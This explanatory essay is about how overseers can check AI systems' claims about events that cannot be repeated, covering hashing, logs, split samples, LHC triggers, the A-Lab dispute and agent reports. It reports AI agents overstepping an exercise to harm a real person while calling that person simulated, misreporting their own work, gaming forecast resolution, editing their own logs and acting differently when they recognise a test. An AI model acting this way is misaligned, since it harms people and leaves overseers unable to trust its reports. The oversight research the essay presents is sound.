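# Overseeing AI claims about events that cannot be checked again

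## Which AI claims cannot be checked again

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways a weaker overseer can supervise an AI system whose work the overseer could not produce or fully check. The overseer is whoever must decide whether to accept the system's claims, which may be a person, an institution, or sometimes a smaller model. Most of the methods assume that the overseer can go back and examine something, but often nothing remains to examine. Suppose an AI system that runs a chemistry laboratory reports that a sample glowed for two seconds on Tuesday afternoon, that a short-lived compound caused the glow, and that the next step of the procedure dissolved the sample in acid. The chemist in charge was at home, and by Friday she must decide whether to spend a month's budget on the compound.

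Cases like hers follow from how such laboratories work. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of experiments run by learned systems, points out that laboratory actions use up finite material and are often irreversible, and that a change in a signal may come from the specimen, drift in the apparatus or an artifact of the measurement. The chemist also cannot assume that the system followed the procedure. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) mentions tests in which an AI assistant for atomic-force microscopy, a technique that maps a surface with a very fine tip, departed from its instructions, a fault the testers named "sleepwalking". *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, concludes that the field now generates candidate discoveries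 faster than it can verify them.

### Why oversight relies on cheap checks

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term "scalable oversight" from a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues to a 2022 paper by Bowman and colleagues, which define it slightly differently. The first describes the problem as making good use of limited human oversight in training, and the second as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. In both, the overseer is short of time or ability, but checking an answer may take far less of either than finding it.

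*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof system that lets an overseer check a long computation by repeating only a few of its questions. The computation keeps consulting an oracle, which is any source that answers single questions, such as a human rater, a sensor, a database or an experiment. An AI system announces the computation's output and commits to an answer for every question the oracle was asked. The paper assumes that the computation is robust, meaning that changing any small fraction ε of the oracle's answers would not change the output. A false output therefore requires more than a fraction ε of the committed answers to be false. The overseer picks k of the answers at random and puts those questions to the oracle again, while a separate proof step establishes that the committed answers lead to the announced output. The chance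 that all k spot checks miss the falsehood is at most (1 − ε)^k. With ε = 0.1 and fifty spot checks, that is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent, however many times the computation consulted the oracle. In the paper's trial, where the oracle was a program that recognises handwritten digits, the overseer put a median of about 76 questions to it. Running the largest computation directly would have taken some 67 million.

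A spot check works because the overseer can consult the oracle again later and get the same answer. Guan and colleagues go further and let the overseer restore a saved state of the AI model before each question, so that no answer can depend on the other questions. Their guarantee fails if a dishonest model can write to storage outside the saved state. An overseer cannot restore a physical sample in this way once it has dissolved.

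The chemist lacks evidence because she did not see the glow, and greater intelligence would not supply it. Her difficulty therefore differs from the one that most of the literature considers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), for instance, describes an overseer who cannot reproduce the reasoning under assessment and must judge it with far fewer resources. Such an overseer would do better with more time, more intelligence or a helpful adversary. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, supplies the adversary.

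An overseer can check a claim about an event in three ways. She can repeat the event and see whether the same thing happens. She can inspect a trace, which is any lasting effect from which she can infer the event, such as a log, a residue or a document. Or she can wait for an outcome that depends on whether the claim was true. A claim is uncheckable if all three methods would fail, now or later, with any resources the overseer could use. Most of what AI systems report about the world falls between uncheckable claims and claims that anyone can look up.

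### Five classes of claim

Transient events are the most familiar class. They end quickly, and only the AI system observes them. The glow is one example. Another is a shop's page that, according to a web agent, showed a price of 19 euros for a few minutes before the shop corrected it.

Some claims cannot be checked again because the evidence was destroyed after existing long enough for anyone to examine it. For example, an AI coding agent deletes a folder and reports that it held only duplicates, or a laboratory system reports the purity of a batch from an assay that consumed the batch. Often the removal was part of the job and is not suspicious.

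One-off experiments are tests that nobody can run a second time under the same conditions. For example, if an AI agent reports that a supplier refused every price below 40 euros, nobody can repeat the negotiation under the same conditions, because the supplier remembers the first one. The best-documented case is the 1976 search for microbes in Martian soil by the Viking landers, which Carol Cleland (2002) describes in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*. A lander injected soil with a nutrient solution containing radioactive carbon, and the soil gave off radioactive carbon dioxide, as living soil on Earth would. Control soil, heated to 160 °C for three hours, gave no such reaction, which was also consistent with life. But when the lander added more nutrient to the original sample, the expected burst of gas did not come, and some of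 the gas already released began to disappear. No one had predicted this combination. After the landers stopped working, the scientists still had every measurement, but they could not run the further experiments that would have distinguished life from an unknown oxidant in the soil. Two of the original investigators continued to insist that they had found life, while most of their colleagues disagreed. Cleland blames the designers for assuming that they could choose all their controls before seeing any data.

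An overseer cannot recheck claims about private data that they are not allowed to see, even if the data exist and are in good order. For example, an AI system with access to a hospital's records might report that 340 of 12,000 patients suffered a certain side effect, or one working inside a company might report that no employee earns less than the legal minimum. Someone with the right permissions could check either claim with a routine count.

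The last kind of claim concerns things that no one will ever observe, such as another person's thoughts or what would have happened otherwise. An AI sales agent might report, for example, that a customer had already decided to buy before the discount came up. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a program that predicts whether a suspect will commit another crime. If the court jails the suspect, nobody can learn whether the prediction was right. These claims have no available ground truth (a correct answer known independently of the system being tested), and they are close to what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls inaccessible information.

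### Four questions that do the sorting

The classes are convenient labels, but a claim can belong to several of them. The glow was transient, its evidence is gone, and if the sample was the last of its batch, the experiment was also a one-off. A hospital may delete its records after the AI system has counted them, which turns private data into destroyed evidence. Four questions are more useful than the labels for deciding what to do next: whether a trace survives, whether the overseer is allowed to see it, whether anyone can repeat the event, and whether any later observation will depend on the claim being true.

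| Claim by an AI system | Trace survives? | Overseer may see it? | Repeatable? | Later observation depends on it? | Check open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sample glowed for two seconds, then dissolved | Yes, if the detector's raw file remains | Yes | Only with a fresh sample | Yes, if the compound is real and useful | Read the raw file; run a fresh sample |
| The deleted folder held only duplicates | Perhaps, in a backup | Yes | No | Yes: programs that need a missing file will fail | Compare the backup; watch for failures |
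| The supplier refused every price below 40 euros | Yes, in the mail server's copy | Yes | No | Weakly | Read the messages in a copy the agent could not edit |
| 340 of 12,000 patients had the side effect | Yes | No | Yes, by someone with access | Perhaps | Have a trusted insider repeat the count |
| The pump will fail by June, with probability 0.8 | None yet | Does not arise | No | Yes | Wait, then score the forecast |
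| The jailed suspect would have offended again | No | Does not arise | No | No | No direct check; look for contradictions among related answers |

Some of these entries go out of date. The backup may last thirty days and the raw file only until the disk is full, so the questions about traces need settling first, while repetition can usually wait. Other entries replace the original case with a similar one. If a fresh sample glows, Tuesday's report becomes more credible but is not confirmed, because the result shows only that samples of this kind can glow. A fresh sample that stays dark may differ from the old one in some way that nobody recorded. The court's files on released suspects are limited in the same way as evidence about the jailed one, since they give a rate for people who resemble him or her except in whatever persuaded the judge to treat the cases differently.

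It also helps to split a report into separate claims before sorting them. The chemist received at least three claims in one sentence: that the detector registered light, that the light came from the sample, and that a short-lived compound produced it. The raw file is enough to check the first claim. To check the second, she needs a reading from the same instrument without the sample, taken at about the same time. Neither can show that the compound produced the light. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, stresses that an agent can run a correct protocol, obtain a genuine measurement and attach an invented mechanism to it, and that the physical experiment will not expose the invention because an assay only establishes whether a result occurred. A reader who sees that the measurement was real may then trust an explanation that nobody has tested.

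### How much of the past survives in its traces

Four of the six claims in the table concern past events that the overseer cannot rerun exactly, so checking them depends almost entirely on the traces those events left. Philosophers of geology and palaeontology, who have to defend knowledge of events that no laboratory can reproduce, have long disagreed about whether to expect good traces.

Cleland is more hopeful. Her argument starts from a difference between past and future that the philosopher David Lewis named the asymmetry of overdetermination. When a baseball breaks a window, it leaves dozens of pieces of glass, a ball on the bedroom floor and an empty frame, and many different small selections of these traces are each enough to infer that the window broke. Causes lack this redundancy. A short circuit alone does not produce a house fire, which also needs flammable material and the absence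 of sprinklers. The asymmetry also explains why a perfect crime is difficult. A criminal can easily prevent a shot by not firing, but after firing must deal separately with footprints, fingerprints, skin and disturbed dust, because wiping away a fingerprint does nothing to a footprint. Forging a past event is hard for the same reason, since the forger leaves traces of the forgery.

Because past events leave so many effects, Cleland argues, the investigator's task is to propose rival explanations and look for a "smoking gun", a trace that one of them explains clearly better than the others. Her main example is the extinction of the dinosaurs. Rock from the end of their era contains about ten parts per billion of the metal iridium, compared with a normal level of about 0.3, which left volcanoes and an asteroid as the plausible sources. Geologists then found quartz in the same layer with a kind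 of shock damage that occurs only in impact craters and at the sites of nuclear explosions. This convinced most of them that an impact had occurred, before anyone had identified the crater. They had also agreed that failing to find a crater would be only weak evidence against an impact, since movements of the Earth's crust might have destroyed it.

Some invented numbers illustrate that last piece of reasoning. Suppose an overseer thinks a report from an AI system is as likely to be true as false, then learns the raw file behind it is missing. If one file in ten goes missing whether or not the report is true, her estimate should stay at one half. If files go missing for one in ten true reports and six in ten false ones, the chance that the report is true falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6), or about 14 percent. The second situation is realistic for laboratories. Xu and colleagues warn that which data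 are missing from an experiment can depend on how the run went and how it came out.

Derek Turner, another philosopher of science, objected to Cleland's optimism in a series of works from 2004 onward, arguing that natural processes also systematically destroy information. He has used an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober: a ball released anywhere on the rim of a bowl ends up at rest at the bottom, and its final position holds no information about where it started. Some questions about the past would then stay open, because the evidence now available supports two hypotheses equally and there is good reason to think that no future evidence will decide between them. Turner gave the colours of the dinosaurs as an example.

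In 2008 Jakob Vinther and colleagues found preserved grains of pigment in a fossil feather, and by 2010 other researchers had inferred from the shapes of such grains that the small dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx* had reddish-brown stripes on its tail. In *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science*, Cleland took the discovery as support for a distinction between processes that degrade information and processes that destroy it. She argued that much of the information that looks destroyed is only degraded, and that better instruments will recover it. But she conceded that an event may leave no trace, and that the information in a trace can fade until it disappears.

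In *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, Turner (2015) admitted losing his bet but still declined to become an optimist. Recovering evidence in one case shows no more about lost evidence in general than failing to recover it in another. How much survives depends on the kind of process, which palaeontologists can study by experiment. For instance, they have heated feathers under pressure and found that the pigment grains shrink. Turner cites a theorem by Sober and Steel that information about a process's starting point decays exponentially if the next state depends only on the present one and any state can eventually lead to any other. If half the information were lost every week, less than half a percent would remain after eight weeks. Even where evidence had been recovered, some questions about color remained open. One team inferred from the shape of its pigment grains that the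 early bird *Archaeopteryx* had black wing feathers, while another mapped chemical residues across a whole feather and found it pale with dark edges and tips.

Turner has the stronger argument on the general question, but Cleland's argument shows an overseer when traces protect against error and deceit, which is when there are many of them and nothing removes them together. Suppose an event leaves twenty traces, each with a one in ten chance of surviving the month. If they survive independently, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. If all twenty are files on one disk that has a one in ten chance of surviving, the chance is 10 percent, the same as for a single file. Computer records tend to be lost or changed together, as in the second case. A single command can clear a directory, and an AI agent with permission to write to its own log can change every copy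 that the log feeds. An agent that sends a message to a supplier is closer to Cleland's criminal, because the mail server, the network provider and the supplier each hold a record that the agent would have to alter separately.

Another limit of Cleland's argument is that it establishes only that traces exist somewhere. She allows that they may be too small, too scattered or too complicated for any human to decode, in which case an overseer could not use them.

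One prominent AI result has already been examined in this way. In 2023 the builders of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that selects, makes and analyses inorganic materials, published a list of compounds it had made. The laboratory's own software had identified each compound from an X-ray diffraction pattern, a record of how the powder scattered X-rays. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with disordered arrangements of atoms, not the new, ordered compounds that A-Lab had reported. In a 2026 *Author Correction*, the original team, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, acknowledged the concerns about identification and novelty. They explained that "new" meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily to science. Their manual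 re-analysis of the patterns upheld the platform's conclusions for 36 of 40 reported successes and was inconclusive for the other four.

Outsiders could get that far without remaking the materials because the patterns had survived and could be argued over. But the four inconclusive compounds are a small instance of Turner's problem, since their patterns are intact and still don't settle the question. More detailed claims also needed finer evidence. Nobody doubted that the robot had made a crystalline powder, but a quick reading of the pattern was not enough to show that the powder was a particular ordered compound and that the compound was new.

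### Scoring a claim when the outcome will become known

If no trace is available but a later observation is coming, the overseer can wait to see whether the pump fails by June. But a single outcome does not show whether 0.8 was a good estimate, since the pump could keep running even if 0.8 was honest. The overseer can decide in advance how the system's reward, or its record of accuracy, will depend on the outcome, and can use a proper scoring rule to calculate it. Under such a rule, a forecaster expects its best score when it reports the probability it actually believes.

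Many natural formulas fail the test. Suppose the overseer scores the forecaster by the probability it gave to whatever happened, so that reporting a probability q of pump failure scores q if the pump fails and 1 − q if it does not. A forecaster that believes the chance of failure is 0.8 expects a score of 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.6q, which rises with q. It expects 0.68 if it honestly reports 0.8 and 0.80 if it reports certainty, so the formula rewards exaggeration.

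The logarithmic score replaces the probability with its natural logarithm. A report of 0.8 earns ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happened and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it did not. (The scores are never positive, but adding the same constant to all of them turns them into payments without affecting the incentive.) If the forecaster's true probability is p and its report is q, it expects

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

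The slope of this expression in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive below q = p, zero at q = p, and negative above it, so the honest report has the highest expected score. With p = 0.8, an honest report has an expected score of −0.50. A cautious report of 0.6 lowers it to −0.59, and an exaggerated report of 0.95 lowers it to −0.64. A forecaster that reports certainty and is wrong receives the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, so in practice an overseer sets limits on the reports, such as 0.01 and 0.99.

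The calculation assumes that somebody will establish whether the event happened. This step is called resolving the forecast, and the scoring rule is only as good as the method used for it. Suppose the true chance of a pump failure is 0.3, but the forecast is resolved from a maintenance log whose author writes "failed" nine times out of ten, whatever the state of the pump. A forecaster that knows this expects a score of −1.12 if it reports 0.3 and a better score of −0.33 if it reports 0.9. The rule still elicits an honest probability, but it is the probability that the author will write "failed", not that the pump will fail. An AI system that can influence the log, or that has learned how its author decides, has a strong incentive to predict the log entry instead of the event.

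It may also be possible to check only some of a system's predictions. A court can score predictions of reoffending only for the suspects it released. The system's predictions about jailed suspects remain unscored, however well it does on the others.

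## Recording evidence before it is lost

On Monday the chemist could still have chosen what the laboratory kept, but by Friday she can only look for whatever it happened to keep. Besides a reading with the holder empty, she would want one from a second detector, to expose any electrical fault in the first. She should also keep the raw signal, not only the software's conclusion that the sample glowed. The Viking scientists had to test explanations that nobody had planned for, and with the raw signal she can at least try an explanation that someone thinks of next year.

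The AI system whose report she will be checking should not make the record. The detector's own software can write the signal to storage that the AI system can read but not alter. As for how long to keep it, the record must last until people have stopped arguing about the claim, which may take years. Suppose the laboratory makes 200 runs a day and each leaves 50 megabytes of raw signal. That comes to 10 gigabytes a day, or 3.65 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk, so deleting files after thirty days would save almost nothing. Samples are more of a burden, since they take up space and decay. Her plan might look like this:

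| What to keep | Who records it | Where it goes | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw signal, with a reading from the empty holder | The detector's software | Storage the AI system cannot alter | Until any dispute over the compound is over |
| Instrument settings and calibration | The detector's software | With the signal | As long as the signal |
| Half of the sample, set aside before the run | A technician | A locked freezer | While the material is stable |
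| The AI system's version, instructions and exchanges with its tools | The software that runs it | A server in another department | While anyone might want to replay the run |
| The AI system's prediction of the result | The AI system, before the run | Its hash with an outside service, the text with the chemist | Until someone has compared it with the result |

### Proving that a file has not changed

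The hash in the last row acts as a fingerprint for a file. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

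A hash lets a person commit to a file without showing it. When the run ends, the detector's software computes the hash of the raw file and sends it to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the pair. The file stays in the laboratory. Months later, the chemist gives the file to a sceptical colleague, who computes the hash again and compares it with the signed one. If they match, the file existed at the stated time and nobody has altered it since.

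A match does not show that the file was true when somebody wrote it. If an AI system invents readings and commits to them immediately afterwards, the file will still match. A match also does not show that there was only one file. Before an experiment with five yes-or-no outcomes, a forecaster could commit to 32 files, one for each combination, and later reveal the one that came true. The overseer can prevent this by requiring a single numbered commitment per experiment.

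If a file has few possible contents, anyone who has its hash can work out the contents by hashing every possibility. A count of patients between 0 and 12,000, for instance, takes at most 12,001 attempts. The author should therefore add a long random number to the file before hashing it, especially if the data is confidential. The timestamp establishes only the latest time the file could have been created. To establish the earliest, the software can include in the file a random number that a public service released that minute. The file must then have been created after the release, although the readings in it could be older.

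An append-only log extends the method to a sequence of events. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so altering entry 500 changes the hash of every later entry, and anyone who kept a recent hash can detect the change. If the operator publishes the latest hash every hour, at most the last hour of entries can be rewritten undetected. Many logs also arrange their hashes in a tree, so a person can confirm that an entry belongs to a log of a million by checking about twenty hashes. The operator can still show different logs to different people, who will find out only if they compare the published hashes. An event that nobody recorded leaves no gap in the log, which is one reason an agent that misreports its own work should not also write the log.

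### Sensors and samples

A sensor can sign its readings as it makes them. A chip inside the sensor holds a secret key and uses it to compute a signature from the reading, the time and a running count. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If it is valid, the reading came from that sensor, or from someone who had extracted its key, and nobody has edited it since it was signed. If the count jumps from 4,117 to 4,119, one reading is missing. But a valid signature doesn't show what caused the reading. If the sensor measures light, a person could shine a torch at it, or an AI system could turn on the room's lamps, and the sensor would sign the reading as usual.

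Duplicate sensors help with that problem to the extent that different things can fool them. Suppose each of two detectors registers a false glow in one run out of 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in the same run about once in 10,000 runs. If half of each detector's false glows come from a fault in a shared power supply, both will be wrong together about once in 200 runs, so adding the second detector removes only half of the errors. A second detector of another type, on a different power supply and a different network, would be better.

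The best-known safeguard for material that a test will use up is the split sample in sports doping control. An athlete divides a urine sample between two bottles, A and B, and seals both while an official watches. The laboratory tests the A sample. If it finds a banned substance, the athlete can demand a test of the B sample and attend its opening. The finding does not stand if the B sample fails to confirm it. Anti-doping organisations can also store samples for up to ten years and test them again when methods improve.

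If the B sample confirms the A sample's result, that rules out most laboratory mistakes made after the split, such as a mislabelled vial. The B sample cannot reveal a substitution made before the athlete closed the bottles, and it gives little protection against tampering if the same people hold both samples. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, one laboratory held both, and Russian agents had found a way to open the supposedly tamper-proof bottles and replace the urine.

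If the chemist had split Tuesday's sample, she could repeat the experiment with the other half, which is much less likely than a fresh sample to differ from the half that glowed. But she would have had half as much material to produce a glow in the first place.

### What the Large Hadron Collider throws away

Unlike the chemist, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider could not keep every file. The European laboratory CERN collided protons in this ring near Geneva until June 2026, when it shut the machine down for an upgrade. Conover (2026) reported in *CERN shutters the Large Hadron Collider for a major transformation* that the new version should switch on in 2030. Until then, physicists have only the collision data they kept.

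They kept very few. Inside CMS, one of the collider's two large general-purpose detectors, bunches of protons crossed up to 40 million times a second. Each crossing, or event, produced about a megabyte of data, so storing everything would have taken 40 terabytes a second, about eleven times what the chemist's laboratory stores in a year. A set of fast electronic filters, the Level-1 trigger, cut 40 million events a second to 100,000, deciding on each within 3.8 microseconds, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025). The trigger permanently discarded 399 of every 400 events, and a second stage of filtering in software then discarded most of the rest.

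A conventional trigger keeps events that match a rule, for example that the sprays of particles leaving the collision carry a large total momentum. An unknown process may not match any rule physicists have written, so CMS added two machine-learning triggers, AXOL1TL and CICADA, that look for anything unusual. Both are built on autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. A network trained only on ordinary collisions reconstructs those well and unusual ones badly, so the size of the error can serve as a score for how unusual a collision is. According to *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025), CICADA treats the energy deposited in the detector as an 18-by-14-pixel image and takes roughly 100 nanoseconds, while AXOL1TL works from a list of up to 19 roughly reconstructed particles and other objects and takes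 50 nanoseconds.

These triggers selected more than four billion events for permanent storage during 2024, according to *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (2026). The events that no other trigger would have kept took up less than one percent of the Level-1 trigger's capacity. ATLAS, the other general-purpose detector, has a counterpart named GELATO, which *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) also describes.

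Physicists cannot go back and check whether a discarded event should have been kept. But CMS also has a "zero-bias" trigger, which picks crossings at random. The two networks learned from these events what ordinary collisions look like, and physicists also use them to measure what the other triggers lose. Suppose the random trigger keeps one crossing in a million (an invented rate), which is 40 a second, or about 3.5 million a day. Physicists apply the ordinary trigger's rules to these stored events to see which ones it would have discarded. If 400 of the stored events contain a certain process and the trigger would have kept 300 of those, its efficiency for that process is 75 percent, give or take about two points. If the trigger collected three million such events over the same period, about four million must have occurred.

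The method works because the selection is random and does not depend on what the trigger would have done. No sample of the events that the trigger kept, however large, could show what it discards. But a random sample is a poor guide to rare events. If a day's 3.5 million random events contain no example of some process, physicists can conclude with 95 percent confidence that it occurs in fewer than about three in 3.5 million crossings. At 40 million crossings a second, the trigger could still be losing up to about 35 such events every second.

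Physicists have to rely on simulation for anything rarer. *Proceedings of "Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation"* (2026) compares the fifth version of AXOL1TL with a conventional momentum trigger on signals from several hypothetical theories, and finds that AXOL1TL catches more of these signals while keeping fewer events in total. This is encouraging, but physicists can simulate only the theories someone has thought of. Real data provide a partial check. AXOL1TL learned nothing about particular particles, yet two known ones, the J/ψ and the Z boson, stand out among the events it selected, and it favoured the rarer, more energetic Z more strongly.

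An overseer can likewise save a random fraction of the records that an AI system chooses to discard. If the chemist's system deletes the files of runs that it classes as failures, separate software could save one deleted file in a hundred, picked by a random number that the system cannot predict. If 10 of the first 200 saved files show a successful run, the system is probably misclassifying about five percent of what it deletes. If the system knew which files would be saved, it could classify only those carefully.

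### Arguing over the A-Lab's powders

The dispute over the list of new materials from A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, shows how much people can settle with a surviving file and what else its owners should have kept. According to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), the robot ground each product into a powder and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes. A neural network proposed which compounds the powder contained. A second program then tested the proposal by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated X-ray pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible.

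Leeman and colleagues worked from the plots in the paper's supplement to repeat the fits, tracing the curves with a program that turns images into numbers. The program had trouble with the dots that marked the measurements, so they reconstructed the measurements by adding the fitted curve to the plotted difference between fit and data. They also lacked the instrument settings and had to estimate the shapes of the peaks. They conceded that the result was worse than the original data, but it was good enough for a detailed critique. They found at least one error in the analysis of 35 of the 36 products that A-Lab had classed as full successes. The most common error, in 24 cases, was assuming an ordered arrangement of atoms without evidence. In 18 cases the fit was too poor to support any conclusion, and three of the compounds were already in the standard database.

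The raw X-ray pattern for one of the compounds, an oxide of magnesium, manganese and nickel, counted against A-Lab's model, in which the magnesium and nickel atoms are ordered. A peak near 18.4 degrees would have 59 percent of the height of the tallest peak if the atoms were ordered, and 33 percent if they were mixed at random. The measured peak was much shorter than A-Lab's model predicted. The pattern for an oxide of lead, tin and antimony was far less useful. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered versions give nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues preferred the known, disordered compound as the simpler explanation, but they could not test that preference with this pattern alone.

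The January 2026 correction changed the count from 41 successes among 58 targets to 36 among 57. Szymanski and colleagues removed the four inconclusive compounds and one that the software's training data had mistakenly included. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces the ordered target or a partly disordered version of it, and reports that none of the 36 patterns has a satisfactory fit without the target. It also acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. The correction also changed the paper's title, which was originally *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*.

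The most common error on the critics' list does not count as an error under that definition of success. The builders can reasonably argue that the robot usually made what they asked for, but the critics were right that this did not amount to discovering dozens of new materials.

If the patterns had not survived, the critics could still have searched databases. They would have found the three known compounds and the disordered relatives of many others, but they could not have shown what was in the powders. The software's list of 41 successes would have stood unless someone made the compounds again, and a failed attempt would have proved little, since only 30 percent of the 353 recipes that A-Lab tried produced their targets. The correction came almost 26 months after the paper, and a rule that deleted raw files after thirty days would have destroyed the evidence before the critics published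 anything.

With numerical files and instrument settings, the critics would not have had to work from the plots. Retained powder would have helped with the cases that the diffraction patterns leave open. A-Lab makes several grams of each material, enough to set some aside for a different kind of measurement, and Xu and colleagues recommend such independent tests wherever diffraction is ambiguous. The same problem arises outside A-Lab. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), which describes attempts to make 34 predicted materials, notes that powder diffraction can reveal disorder only if someone fits both an ordered and a disordered model to the data. If a laboratory stores only its best fit, nobody else can make that comparison.

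### Replaying an AI system from a saved state

When the one-off event is something an AI system did, investigators have an advantage over chemists because they can copy the system and run it again. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this after an incident of its own. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* traces them to a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had run the exercise 122 times with several models, and agents took such action in 10 of the runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 10 involved its model Claude Mythos 5, which did the exercise 43 times.

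In the most serious run, Mythos 5 took harmful action against a real person while stating that the person was a simulated part of the exercise. The model might have made an honest mistake because it lacked information. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this possibility by replaying the run with more information (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI, first released October 2026).

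The investigators restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work, not from its exact state. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the surrounding software regularly summarizes the work so far and the model continues from the summary. The investigators produced such a summary from the original transcript at a point just before a key step. They replaced wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet connection replied in place of the model's tools, so nothing the model did could reach anyone.

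The investigators then added up to 16 statements to the summary, indicating that the person was real and had no connection with the exercise. They tested nine levels of added information, with 25 runs per model at each level. With all 16 statements, Mythos 5 continued the harmful course in all 25 runs. When the investigators also added an explicit instruction not to do so, it continued in three of 25. But when they stopped the task and asked it directly, it answered more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope, once they had added about four statements.

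The original run could not have provided this comparison, because it happened only once, with one set of information. The replays are good evidence that a lack of information does not explain the behaviour. Twenty-five runs is a small sample, but if the model's true rate of continuing were below 89 percent, it would continue in all 25 less than one time in twenty. The rate under the explicit instruction is much less certain, because three runs out of 25 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

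Replays are much weaker evidence about what happened in the original run. A model normally chooses each word partly at random, so two runs from the same starting point can diverge within a sentence. Storing the random numbers helps, but small differences in how the hardware rounds its calculations can still change the outcome. If Mythos 5 takes unsanctioned action in nine of 43 runs, a single fresh run has about a 79 percent chance of showing none, and an investigator would need 13 fresh runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the problem. A harmless replay therefore does not rule out harmful behaviour in the original run, and a harmful one shows only that the system is capable of such behaviour. AISI needed the transcript and the network records to establish what the model did in the original run. It has shared the transcripts with Anthropic and is also sharing them with METR, an independent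 evaluation organisation, which matters because AISI was investigating its own test and Anthropic its own model.

A replay also cannot establish why the model acted as it did. Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, but they point out that both come from the system under investigation and that it is unclear how to verify either. The answers also depended on how the question was worded. When the investigators asked whether continuing would harm a real person, six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued despite saying that it would. When they asked only whether the person was real, they found a clear mismatch between what the models said and did in just three.

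A model may also notice that it is in a replay. The investigators left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it recognised simulations too often. In a separate set of 100 invented scenarios, it stated in 89 percent of runs that its tools' replies were fabricated, compared with 24 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer Anthropic models more often suspected that the scenarios were a test of their conduct, and they also behaved better. Mythos 5 reached the most serious stage of misconduct in 60 percent of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent, and the newer Opus 5.5 in none. The investigators could not tell how much of the improvement came from better conduct and how much from recognising the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 percent of runs, so its replays are easier to interpret.

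Keeping every tool reply from the original run would make a replay more realistic, but the recorded replies fit only until the model takes a step it did not take the first time. After that, the simulator has to invent replies, which gives the model a new chance to notice that the run is simulated.

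## Comparing an AI agent's report with the record of its work

AISI's investigators could read a transcript of every run, but most people who hand work to an AI agent read only its final message. That message is therefore the most common claim about a past event that an overseer receives. The work usually also leaves an execution record, a log in which the surrounding software records each file the agent opened, each command it ran and the results.

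Suppose the chemist asks an agent to go through the week's 40 spectra overnight, and finds a one-sentence report in the morning. She splits it into single claims, looks in the record for the entries that each claim should have produced, and gives each claim a label:

| Claim in the report | What the record contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| It read all 40 spectra | Contents of 31 files | Contradicted |
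| It ran the baseline correction | The command, which finished without an error | Supported |
| All 12 quality checks passed | Eleven passes and a failure | Contradicted |
| It did not alter the raw data | No command that names the raw files | Supported, if the record is complete |
| The peaks agree with published values | Nothing | Unsupported |

Finding no entry for an action in the record contradicts a claim that it happened only if the action would have left one. The agent can read a file only through a tool call, which would appear in the record, so it did not read the nine spectra that have no entry. It could have compared the peaks with values learned in training, which would leave no entry. Claims that something did not happen need the most care, because a script can overwrite a folder of files without naming any of them. To check a claim that the raw files were not changed, the chemist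 would do better to compare their hashes from before and after the run.

None of these labels establishes that the agent lied. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a report dishonest only if it conflicts with what the system judged true when it made the report. An agent that has lost track of a failed check may sincerely report a pass. If there is no evidence of the agent's judgment, the paper calls its honesty "inconclusive", even when the log proves the report false. The chemist can reject the report either way, but whoever has to repair the agent needs to know whether it lied, and some researchers look for evidence of that in the model's internal state.

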